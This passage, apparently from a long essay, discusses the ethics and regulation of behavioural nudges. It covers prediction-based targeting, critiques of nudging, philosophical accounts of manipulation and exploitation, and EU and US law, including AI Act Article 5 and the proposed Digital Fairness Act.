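where P is the probability of filing on time, α(x) depends on everything the college knows about the student, and t is 1 if the student gets reminders and 0 otherwise. Because β is the same for everybody, the change in probability is roughly βP(1 − P), so students in the middle of the range gain most.

| Which half gets the reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
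|---|---|
| Students least likely to file | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effects according to the simple model | 75% |

Targeting the students who seemed to need help most worked considerably worse than choosing students at random. Starting with those most likely to file anyway did well. This is probably because a text message can help a student who is close to filing finish, but can't do much for one who has dropped out or doesn't intend to renew. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a paper on self-control and decision-making, describes research consistent with this explanation, in which a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option.

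The simple model beat the forest because differences in how students respond are hard to measure. Estimating an effect requires comparing groups of students, and estimates from small groups are noisy. The simple model uses the whole sample to estimate one number. It still relies heavily on prediction, because it needs an estimate of how likely each student is to file, but it doesn't put the least likely students first. The forest did better in simulations where students' responses varied much more.

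Sellers face the same problem. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza in which a company used an offer to try to keep customers from leaving. Targeting the customers most likely to leave worked considerably worse than targeting those the offer was most likely to persuade to stay. A public agency that only records who missed a deadline would struggle to estimate whose behaviour a nudge is most likely to change.

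In the New York trial, reminding half the students under the best targeting rule achieved 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% without targeting. The difference is nearly two extra students filing on time for every hundred in the trial. But texts are so cheap that a college would normally remind everyone and get the full benefit, and the researchers found no sign that reminders put anyone off. Targeting is more valuable when help is scarce, as with an adviser's time, though the students who respond best to an adviser may not be the ones who respond best to a text.

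Students who were still enrolled when the reminders went out responded much more than those who had left, and splitting students by enrolment alone separated strong from weak responders about as well as the forest did. The researchers worked out each rule's results from the original trial, using students whose data had not shaped the rule, but they did not test any of the rules in a new trial.

The best rule also depends on the objective. Athey and colleagues counted every application equally, and by that measure reminding the half of students most likely to file produces more than twice as many extra applications as reminding the other half. A college could still sensibly remind the half least likely to file if it thought aid mattered more than twice as much to those students, and it would know how many applications it was giving up.

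### Choosing the nudge

Prediction may be more useful for choosing a nudge than for choosing whom to send it to. Suppose an agency has ten possible nudges, whose true effects have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and a model's forecasts have a correlation of r with those effects. If everything follows a normal distribution, the nudge with the best forecast has an expected effect of about

$$\mu+1.54\,r\,\sigma.$$

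Replication Index reran Maier and colleagues' method and estimated that nudge effects vary around a mean of 0.04, with σ at about 0.3. The agency can expect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations if its forecasts are useless (r = 0) and 0.27, nearly seven times as much, if r = 0.5. To get this gain, it only needs to predict how the population will respond, not how each individual will.

The calculation is too optimistic for most agencies, because that spread covers interventions as different as cafeteria portions and tax letters, and the effects of ten versions of the same letter will vary much less. It is also unclear how accurate the forecasts would be. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues argue that researchers need to predict which treatment works, for whom and when, but that little published evidence shows whether a nudge that works in one setting will work in another. The analysis that Stehlík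 describes found no reliable way to tell the successful settings from the rest. GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments are more encouraging, though its forecasts of megastudies were less accurate.

### Changing people or changing the rules

Some behavioural scientists think that even well-chosen nudges are a distraction. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish policies that help individuals cope with a system from policies that change the system. They had spent about two decades working on the first kind, encouraging people to save more, lose weight or use less energy. They came to believe this was a mistake, partly because the effects were modest.

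Even a nudge that greatly changes behaviour may achieve little. In a Swiss trial, energy suppliers moved customers to a more expensive green tariff unless they objected, and over 85% of individuals stayed on it for years. But the change of tariff did not lead to more wind turbines. The suppliers mostly reassigned existing green electricity, and there would not have been enough for everyone.

Their bigger worry is that nudges weaken support for stronger measures. In experiments by Loewenstein and two colleagues, people who heard about a green-energy nudge became less willing to support a carbon tax. In a Japanese study, households asked to report what they did to save energy were also less supportive of such a tax. Companies have an interest in encouraging this effect. Loewenstein told Carnegie Mellon University that the drinks and packaging industry was behind the Keep America Beautiful campaign,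 which blamed litter on individuals when the industry wanted to avoid bottle-return laws.

The evidence on whether nudges weaken support for policies such as a carbon tax is mixed. Chater and Loewenstein cite a meta-analysis in which environmentally friendly behaviour reduced policy support only slightly. In Loewenstein's experiments, support for the carbon tax rose again once people learned how little the nudge would achieve. Exaggerated claims for nudges seem to cause much of the loss of support, which is a good reason to publish the 1.4-point figure rather than the 8.7-point one.

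The article drew dozens of replies. Chater and Loewenstein report in their response, *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, that most were sympathetic but that Sunstein, Thaler and Michael Hallsworth thought the concerns misplaced or overstated. Sunstein called Chater and Loewenstein's account of corporate influence a conspiracy theory. The two reply that companies can each lobby for their own interests without conspiring, and that political scientists of every persuasion take such lobbying for granted.

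Two other critics, Johnson and Dana, accept that regulation changes behaviour more than nudging does, but they urge caution because a bad regulation also does more harm than a bad nudge. This is a strong point, since a badly designed tax can do damage for years, and concentrated interests may help to write it, whereas a useless letter wastes only some postage. Chater and Loewenstein agree on the need for caution, and in 2023 they did not claim that changing the system is always better. Their later book, *It's on You* (2026), takes a harder line, and its publisher describes it as a case for rejecting nudge policies.

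The two kinds of policy also overlap. Automatic enrolment is a nudge to the employee, but a law that requires employers to offer it changes the system. Still, the size of their effects can differ greatly. In the earlier invented example, half of the 300 subscribers who wanted to leave a streaming service completed the six steps to cancel. A reminder with the average effect found by the nudge units would help about four more to leave, while a rule requiring one-click cancellation would help 120 more. The 120 depends on invented numbers, but even a well-targeted reminder leaves the six steps in place.

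Governments have preferred to work on individuals partly because the results are easy to measure. An agency can send different letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, but it can't give half of them a different tax system. Simulated people could reduce this imbalance, because a designer can try a hundred tax systems on them. Chater and Loewenstein strongly endorse writing rules for people as they are rather than for ideally rational ones, which they call behavioural mechanism design. The design loop attempts this too, but it only partly makes up for the missing trials, because behavioural models are least reliable for rules that nobody has lived under.

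Better predictions also won't help much where a bad rule survives because somebody profits from it. Chater and Loewenstein argue that in such cases people often know roughly what to do, as they did about smoking long before governments acted, but lack the political support to do it. The two researchers want behavioural scientists to help build that support. Models that forecast how voters will respond to an argument could help with this, but they could equally help a company that wants to stop the reform.

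## When influence respects a person and when it exploits them

Thaler and Sunstein gave the standard defence of nudging in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), a few years before the book *Nudge*. They imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. She can arrange it to make her customers better off, to make them as obese as possible, or at random. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend a random or malicious order. They think even a committed libertarian can accept putting the fruit before the desserts, because this forces nobody to eat the fruit.

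The case for influencing people by arranging their choices depends on three claims: some arrangement is unavoidable, people can still choose whatever they like, and the arrangement makes them better off by their own standards.

Influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put something first and a pension plan has to do something about employees who never return the form. Even making everyone choose is a policy, and many employees would rather not have to. This does not make paternalism unavoidable, because by Thaler and Sunstein's own definition a policy is paternalistic only if someone selects it in order to make people better off. A cafeteria director who set out the food in order of delivery would influence her customers without being paternalistic. Cato Unbound, an online magazine run by the libertarian Cato Institute, published the complaint that calling paternalism inevitable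 is itself a framing trick, because people tend to accept a question in the form they first hear it.

The claim also covers fewer cases than its defenders sometimes suggest. An employer can't avoid having a default, but nobody has to send a message at the moment a model predicts the recipient will be weakest.

Thaler and Sunstein would let the director do more than change the order of the food. The director could move the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one, as long as the desserts are not hard to find. Diners would still be free to choose dessert, and some would be grateful for the help. But a streaming service that makes its customers click through six screens to cancel also leaves them free to cancel. The argument needs a clearer limit than "not hard to find" on how much effort a designer may add.

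Thaler and Sunstein's best evidence that people choose badly by their own standards comes from pensions. Employees brought their investment statements to a laboratory, where researchers showed them the retirement income they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was their own, and the other two matched the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

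When a planner can't run such a test, Thaler and Sunstein suggest, among other things, choosing the arrangement from which the fewest people opt out. This is a poor guide where inertia is strong, because few people opt out of anything. For example, a subscription that renews automatically can look popular by this measure for months after its customers have stopped wanting it.

### Steering people without persuading them

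The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made the best-known objection to nudging in a 2010 essay, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length. They separate freedom, or what a person can choose, from autonomy, or the control a person has over their own evaluations and deliberation. A default hardly affects freedom, but if it works through inertia, the result partly reflects the designer's tactics and not just the employee's judgement. Hausman and Welch think a government that respects its citizens should be reluctant to influence them by anything except rational persuasion.

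They even suggest that hidden influence can be worse than open coercion. If the government made people brush their teeth by flashing a subliminal message during television programmes, the viewers would not have decided to brush them, whereas a driver who grudgingly obeys a seat-belt law has at least decided to obey it.

Hausman and Welch exempt many nudges from this objection. If inertia or framing would have shaped a choice anyway, deliberately arranging the options makes the choice no less the person's own, although it does impose one person's will on another. Cooling-off periods counteract mistakes without favouring any option. Hausman and Welch concede that an attempt at rational persuasion may succeed because of a warm smile rather than a sound argument. But even if purely rational persuasion were impossible, they would still see a large difference in attitude between someone who offers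 reasons and someone who takes advantage of inattention.

Yashar Saghai argued in 2013 that an influence can work on automatic thinking and still leave people in control, provided they can easily notice and resist it. Andreas Schmidt and Bart Engelen, who reviewed the debate in 2020, also treat worries about autonomy as reasons to examine particular nudges rather than reject all of them. Saghai's standard seems reasonable for a reminder letter. It is harder to meet when a behavioural model selects the nudge, because a system that sends each person the message with the highest predicted response will tend to choose the one that person resists least.

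In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) focuses on whether people can notice a nudge. He argues that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges typically work better "in the dark". People buying a new car will often add an expensive radio, but if the radio is out of stock that day, they would not pay that much for it the next day. Once someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. Similarly, a sign explaining why fruit is placed first in a cafeteria might make the arrangement less effective.

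The evidence on this point is more favourable to nudging than Bovens expected. In a 2015 study by George Loewenstein and three colleagues, people filled in a hypothetical form about end-of-life care, and the default influenced even those who knew about it. A designer may therefore lose little by being open, but if the influence survives disclosure, disclosure doesn't protect people much.

Bovens also proposes that a watchful person must be able to detect each individual nudge, even if most people never do. If a government announced that it would fight obesity by hiding subliminal pictures of people happily eating carrots in television programmes, everyone would know what kind of technique it was using. But nobody could detect a particular use of it without special equipment, or check that the government wasn't also hiding advertisements for the governing party. In a cafeteria, anyone can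 look along the counter and work out what the director has done. Being able to detect each nudge protects the minority who voted against being nudged, and it lets people raise the alarm when a government oversteps its mandate.

Other critics, such as Till Grüne-Yanoff, object to the power that nudging gives officials, even well-meaning ones. An essay published by the Cato Institute argues that soft paternalism is harder to monitor than a tax or a ban, and that governments have strong incentives to abuse any skill at persuasion. Bovens mentions the reply that advertisers already use these techniques, so a government that gave them up might have little chance of reducing obesity. That is a reason for a government to want this power, but it doesn't show how citizens could check it. Publishing every trial would help them do so, and the complete records of the two American nudge units suggest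 that this is feasible.

### One gambler and two messages

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Suppose a man has given up gambling, and a model predicts from his old betting records that he is likely to start again at eleven on Friday night, just after payday. A support service uses the prediction to send him the message "You've gone 40 days without a bet. Would you like to talk to someone?" A betting company uses it to send him the message "Free £10 bet, only until midnight."

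*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. A companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), gives the example of journalists' reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering such a tool. The free bet fits the definition if the man doesn't know why it arrived at eleven. The support message has the same hidden timing and targets the same weakness. Whether the message counts as manipulation depends on whether "exploiting" a weakness means profiting from it or just making use of it.

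Suppose the betting company adds the line "We sent you this because you usually bet around now." The influence is no longer hidden, so it is not manipulation by this definition, but the man is no safer. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses a similar case to argue that manipulation need not be hidden. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other openly drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes how pleasant being drunk is, until she relapses and loses the promotion. He does not hide his aim, yet he has clearly manipulated her. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. That puts the burden on victims and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

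Klenk's own view is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they have to do it. On this view, the free bet is manipulative, with or without the extra line, if the company chose it simply because it brings customers back. The support message is not manipulative if the service chose it to remind the man of his own reasons for stopping, but it is manipulative if the service simply sent whichever of fifty messages had the highest predicted success.

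This has an awkward consequence for anyone who uses a behavioural model to help people. The standard way to use one is to choose the situation s that maximises the expected value of an objective V. Nothing in that calculation represents whether s gives the person a reason, so on Klenk's account anyone who relies on it alone is manipulating people, even if V is their welfare. To avoid this, the designer would have to restrict the search:

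$$\max_{s\in R}\ \sum_a p(a\mid x,s)\,V(a),$$

where R contains only messages that show the person true and relevant reasons. The helpful explanations in Li and Yin's experiment would not have qualified, because the researchers had chosen them only for their effect. Klenk accepts that careless influence can be permissible, as it often is between parents and small children, so calling a message manipulative in this sense doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

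Robert Noggle argues that to manipulate someone is to try to give them a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards. The midnight deadline does this, since it creates a feeling of urgency that only the company's own decision justifies. The support message draws the man's attention to something that matters to him, so it isn't manipulative even if its timing is secret, though it would be if it exaggerated the danger. Noggle's account is less clear about a plain, accurate list of Saturday's odds sent at eleven on Friday, because we can't call the resulting desire faulty without knowing how much the man ought to want to bet.

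In a 2016 book quoted by Klenk, Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By that standard, a one-hour deadline late at night is more manipulative than an offer to talk. Klenk objects that much harmless influence doesn't engage reflection either. Sunstein's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, addresses the same difficulty by distinguishing manipulation from unobjectionable influences, including many nudges.

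All these accounts condemn the ordinary version of the free bet, but they disagree about the support message and about the version of the bet that openly states its purpose. Both versions of the bet exploit the man, because the company profits from his weakness at his expense, and this may matter more for his safety than the disagreement does. Exploitation doesn't depend on secrecy, and the experiment with the bank's chatbot suggested that openness may not even reduce the company's influence.

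The support service isn't exploiting him in any version. He might still resent its message if he learned that software had chosen the words for their effect on men like him.

### What a prediction leaves out

Saying that the bet harms this man assumes that someone knows what is good for him. He has made that fairly clear by giving up gambling, but in most cases people haven't told anyone what they want, and a designer has to infer it.

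A behavioural model supplies the probabilities, p, but not the objective, V. A seller can easily measure its objective, because revenue appears in its accounts. Someone who wants to help people has to estimate their welfare. Economists usually estimate welfare from people's choices, but the reason for helping was that some of those choices are mistakes.

Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* that a cafeteria director can't just give customers what they want, because if the order of the food changes their choices, they have no well-formed preferences for her to follow. Yet *Nudge* promises to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that to keep this promise, a planner has to work out what each person would choose with full attention,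 complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Following Hausman, they call this preference purification.

They illustrate the difficulty with a 1990 experiment on coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug asked for $7.12 to give it up. The usual explanation is that people give extra weight to losses. If the mug is worth v and a loss counts k times as much as a gain, then

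$$v=3.12,\qquad kv=7.12,\qquad k\approx 2.3.$$

An economist who regards the extra weight k as a bias can set it to 1 and conclude that the mug is really worth $3.12. But suppose the mug is really worth w = $7.12, and people undervalue what they don't yet own by the same factor, so that w/k = $3.12. This second model predicts exactly the same choices as the first, so more data of the same kind can't decide between them. The models differ only in what they imply is good for people, and a model could predict choices perfectly without settling that.

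Better reasoning may not stop the way options are presented from influencing a person's choice. Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether the position of the cake would still affect him. He now knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, but there may be no uniquely correct way to weigh one against the other. If there isn't, he can follow his inclination, which still favours whatever is at the front, without making an error of reasoning. On this view, economists who try to remove Joe's mistakes are looking for an "inner rational agent", and psychology gives no reason to think that one exists.

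The problem is more serious in some cases than in others. Infante and colleagues accept that when energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, paying more for it is a mistake. The same is true of the two index funds and of many of the clearest cases of exploitation. Diets and savings are harder cases, because people have to trade one good thing for another.

### Replies to the critique

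Sunstein replied in a 2018 comment that the aim is welfare and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, considers this reasonable but thinks it gives up the original promise. If Nancy would approve of saving after a nudge to save, and of spending after a nudge to spend, her approval can't show which is better for her.

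Hausman had earlier disputed parts of the critique, but he now accepts that Thaler and Sunstein's argument relies on an inner rational agent. He instead defends nudging on the grounds that policymakers know some rules of thumb about what is good for most people, such as that fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse and that health is good. He considers these rules a questionable basis for coercion but enough to justify putting the fruit at the front, since anyone who wants the mousse can easily take it.

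This is probably the best defence of ordinary nudges, but it works only when the nudge is weak and almost no one disputes the benefit. It also openly relies on the policymaker's judgement of what is good for people, something Thaler and Sunstein had hoped to avoid.

Others still try to defend purification. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes rationality in how people reason from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist could use structural rationality as a standard for Joe's preferences without supposing that he has a perfect reasoner inside him. This answers the psychological complaint, but it doesn't obviously help with the mug, where either way of making the valuations consistent produces attitudes that fit together equally well.

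*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the conflict as an impossibility result. If what is good for people has to follow their choices, and their choices depend on how the options are arranged, then what is good for them also depends on the arrangement. A planner who wants a single answer has to overrule some of their choices.

Robert Sugden would give up the search for true preferences. He would judge an arrangement by what it allows people to choose, whether or not their choices are consistent. In the simplest form of this opportunity criterion, an arrangement that offers everything another offers, and something more, is at least as good. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes the wider project as replacing utilitarianism with contractarianism, so that the question becomes what rules people could agree to instead of what would maximise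 their welfare. Officials then act for citizens as an agent acts for a client, and a client may well want an agent to respect choices that depend on the context.

This works well in the case of the streaming service. The six-step version takes away the opportunity to cancel with one click, and nobody has to decide whether subscribers are right to leave. A behavioural model could still help by predicting how many of the people who want to cancel would manage to do so.

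The criterion is less useful to a pension trustee. Employees can choose any contribution rate whether the default is 3% or 6%, so their opportunities are the same, but the trustee still has to pick a default. If the gambler asks a betting company to close his account and refuse him a new one, he wants fewer options on Friday night, and it is hard to explain why the company should agree if only opportunities count.

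### When everyone sees something different

Yeung (2016) argues in *‘Hypernudge’* that large-scale data analysis makes nudging far more powerful. She compares a speed hump with the directions from Google Maps. The hump never changes and slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car. If a driver ignores the directions, the software works out a new route from the car's position and the traffic. Yeung calls such systems hypernudges. They adjust to each person's behaviour, return data to the company that runs them, and use trends in the whole population to improve what every user sees. A hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas Facebook can change what millions of people see at once. In one experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to find out whether emotions spread between them.

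Personalisation could make nudges fairer. Hausman's rules of thumb hold for most people, so a single default suits some people badly. Suppose half of a company's employees would do best to save 3% of their pay and the other half 9%. A default of 6% is three points wrong for everyone. A personalised default of 3% or 9% is exactly right with probability q and six points wrong otherwise, so its average error is 6(1 − q) points, which is less than three if the model is right more than half the time.

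But large errors may do disproportionate harm. If harm grows with the square of the error, it is 9 under the common default and 36(1 − q) under the personalised one, so the model has to be right more than 75% of the time. Digital twins would fall well short, putting only about 56% of people in the correct half on new questions. An employer that knows everyone's age and salary could probably do better, but it would still face the knowledge problem, because its records show what people contributed under earlier defaults, not what was best for them.

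Accurate prediction also weakens the claim that people remain free to choose. A designer who sets one default for everyone knows that some people will opt out but not who. With a good model of each person, the designer can give each one the version they are least likely to refuse, even though everyone formally has the same options.

Personalisation also makes public scrutiny harder. Bovens's watchful citizen can see the whole cafeteria counter, but someone who reads a personalised message can't see what other people received or what the sender had predicted about them. Suppose a betting company sends a harmful offer to one customer in a thousand. An investigator with 100 randomly chosen accounts has less than a 10% chance of receiving one. If the company sends the offers only to customers who look like recovering gamblers, an investigator whose accounts don't fit that profile will receive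 none.

### Where the usual tests fail

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt a publicity test from the philosopher John Rawls, which says that a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. The same test would rule out a company's plan to send free bets to people who are trying to give up gambling, because few executives would defend one. But an executive could defend "personalised offers" without knowing whom the software had picked. The test works better if the company has to defend the results, such as the share of its offers that reached people whose betting showed signs of harm. This requires someone outside the company to have access to those results.

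Easy exit is simpler to check, since anyone can count the steps needed to cancel a subscription or leave a pension plan. It protects people who know they want to leave and remember to do it, but not those who take months to reconsider a subscription. Leaving also doesn't undo harm that happens quickly, since a gambler may lose his wages before he closes his account.

The support service and the betting company differ in whose interest their influence serves, but motives are often mixed. A bank that recommends a suitable credit card profits from it, and the customer may benefit too. The same free bet may exploit one man and give another an enjoyable evening, and the company can only estimate how likely each outcome is for a given customer.

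Consent would avoid much of the guesswork. Thaler and Sunstein describe a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree in advance to save more whenever they get a raise. Bovens thinks that people who choose a nudging partner, or a job at an openly paternalistic company, have little to complain about. Electing a paternalistic government is different, because the minority who voted against it never agreed to its nudges. Yeung argues that individual notice and consent don't make hypernudges legitimate either. Someone who accepts a betting company's terms when they join can't foresee what its software will learn about them.

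Even specific and well-informed consent may not settle what the support service should do. Suppose it asks the man on a Monday, when he is calm, whether it may contact him at difficult moments and what it should say. He agrees, but on Friday night he tells it to leave him alone. If the service obeys, it abandons him at the moment he had asked for help. If it continues, it has to claim that his answer on Monday reflects what he really wants.

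## What the law forbids

The support service's question is easier to answer under European data protection law than in philosophy. If the service relies on the man's consent to use his betting records, he can withdraw that consent at any time, so it has to stop once he tells it on Friday night to leave him alone. This applies whichever of his two answers reflects what he really wants.

Few laws forbid predicting what someone will do. Most of the relevant laws restrict what data a company may use to make a prediction, what it may do with the prediction, or which channels it may use to send a message based on it.

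### Manipulation and exploitation in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both have applied since February 2025 to companies that sell AI systems and to those that use them. The fine for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the bans, but they don't bind the courts. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because the fines are so high.

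| | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
| Result | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

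Every element in a column has to be present, and a plausible causal link has to connect them.

Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice. Purposefully manipulative techniques, which matter most for behavioural models, aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or moments of weakness. One of the Commission's examples is a message tailored to someone's personal data.

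The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". A system may break the rule if it picked up manipulative tactics from its training data. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. On this point the law is closer to Klenk, who thinks manipulation can be open, than to Susser and colleagues.

An authority only has to show that the technique is likely to distort the decisions of an average member of the group it targets, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. If the messages are so personalised that an average makes little sense, the authority can consider a particular individual instead.

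The list of vulnerabilities in point (b) is closed. One of them, a specific social or economic situation, can mean extreme poverty, heavy debt or even temporary unemployment. The European Commission does not count loneliness as such a situation because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still break point (a). The gambler is a borderline case. Point (b) would probably cover him only if he were deep in debt or if his addiction counted as a disability, meaning a long-term impairment that hinders his participation in society.

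A company can't avoid point (b) by targeting poor postcodes instead of poor people. An accidental bias against poor people becomes exploitation if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to seriously harm them, but doesn't correct it. By the same reasoning, a betting company whose model singles out addicts, though it wasn't designed to, would have a weak defence once the company knew.

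Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, but bruises don't usually count as significant harm. Significance depends on how severe the harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts.

### A lonely customer and a relapsing patient

Suppose an online shop predicts from a customer's browsing when she feels lonely and sends her offers at those times. A health service predicts when a patient is likely to start drinking again and sends him a reminder of his own reasons for stopping. Both time their messages for when a model predicts the person will be weakest.

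The shop's method probably counts as manipulative. The European Commission gives a similar example of a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. If the shop told the customer what it was doing and she freely agreed, its messages would look more like lawful persuasion.

But the case against the shop will usually fail because the harm is not significant. A customer who buys a €30 blanket she doesn't need has not suffered significant harm. If she buys something most nights until she owes thousands, she may well have, because cumulative effects count. Her debts might also bring her under point (b), as might her age if she is 80 and her memory is failing. Under that point, nobody would need to show that the shop had impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The case therefore depends more on how much she could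 lose than on how the shop made its prediction.

The health service faces much less legal risk. The European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, and concludes that it is unlikely to cause significant harm, since the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits are lasting. An honest reminder is milder than subliminal techniques. Klenk would probably call the chatbot manipulative, but Article 5 doesn't ban manipulation that does no serious harm. The Act also exempts lawful medical treatment under certain conditions, and the Commission does mention the patient's explicit consent when it discusses that exemption.

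The answer could change if the service used the same prediction to sell the patient an expensive and useless treatment. One of the examples under point (b) is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, postponing many obligations for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists the existing Article 5 bans among the rules the Omnibus left unchanged. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December.

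Enforcement of the AI Act started on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model and those inside the very largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, including a shop's marketing software. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, although the deadline for appointing them had passed in August 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

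By September, Denmark's digital agency had completed its first inspections for banned practices, including some in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The Act's first enforcement test seems to concern lab incidents instead (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). No authority seems to have announced a fine for manipulation or exploitation under Article 5, so nobody yet knows how a court would interpret "significant harm".

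### Limits on profiling and political advertising

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies earlier, when a company collects data and uses it to predict something about a person, which is called profiling. The company needs a legal basis for profiling, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. People have an absolute right to stop profiling for direct marketing, but they have to know about it and object.

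Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes information that reveals such facts only indirectly. A predicted relapse is almost certainly health data, so the health service needs the patient's explicit consent or another specific exemption to use it. The shop's prediction of loneliness may not be health data. The health service could therefore face stricter data rules than the shop, because these rules depend more on how sensitive a fact is than on its intended use.

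The Digital Services Act adds limits for online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that publish what their users provide. Platforms may not target advertisements using profiles built on sensitive data, or show profile-based advertisements to anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. The Act also forbids them from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but exempts practices that consumer law or the GDPR already covers. These limits do not apply to a shop that sells only its own goods, or to a subscription streaming service, even if it makes subscribers click through six screens to cancel.

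The rules for political advertising are much stricter. Since October 2025, a campaign targeting online advertisements in the EU may use only data it has collected from the person concerned, who must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The campaign may not use profiles based on sensitive data, which include political opinions, or target people more than a year below voting age. Cambridge Analytica's method would break the first of these rules, because most of its data was collected through people's friends, who had taken a quiz.

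Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU. Both blamed the new regulation, which they considered unclear or unworkable. Their withdrawal removed untargeted advertisements too, and it may have changed campaigning more than the limits on targeting would have. Tailoring seems to add little to a single good message, but a party can't advertise even that message if platforms won't sell it space. Limits on targeting also do little about chatbots that persuade people without using a profile of them.

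### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would close some of these gaps. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid any trader, not just a platform, to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The streaming service would have to defend its six screens. For the most widespread infringements, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

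The proposal goes less far on prediction. Article 12 would extend the rules that bind platforms on minors and sensitive data to other traders. The Commission had earlier favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 does not include one. The shop could therefore keep timing its offers to customers' loneliness, unless the practice broke a more general rule.

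Article 13 would forbid personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The trader would not have to collect any more data to find out. But sellers can exploit vulnerable customers using predictions that fall short of this certainty. Suppose one in ten of a shop's customers are vulnerable, and a model picks out a group in which three in ten are. Charging that group more could be very profitable, yet the shop would not know with reasonable certainty that any particular member was vulnerable.

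The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states may change it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome much of it but leave open whether it would protect people well enough from personalised pricing and AI agents. If it passes in its current form, it will apply twelve months after it enters into force.

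### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. Its main tool is an older law that lets the Federal Trade Commission act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

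Many of the screens in the Amazon Prime case fit these definitions fairly well. The lonely customer's case is harder, because the shop has told her nothing false and would argue that she could easily have avoided the loss by not buying. The Commission could reply that she had no way to guard against timing she didn't know about, but that argument would be new.

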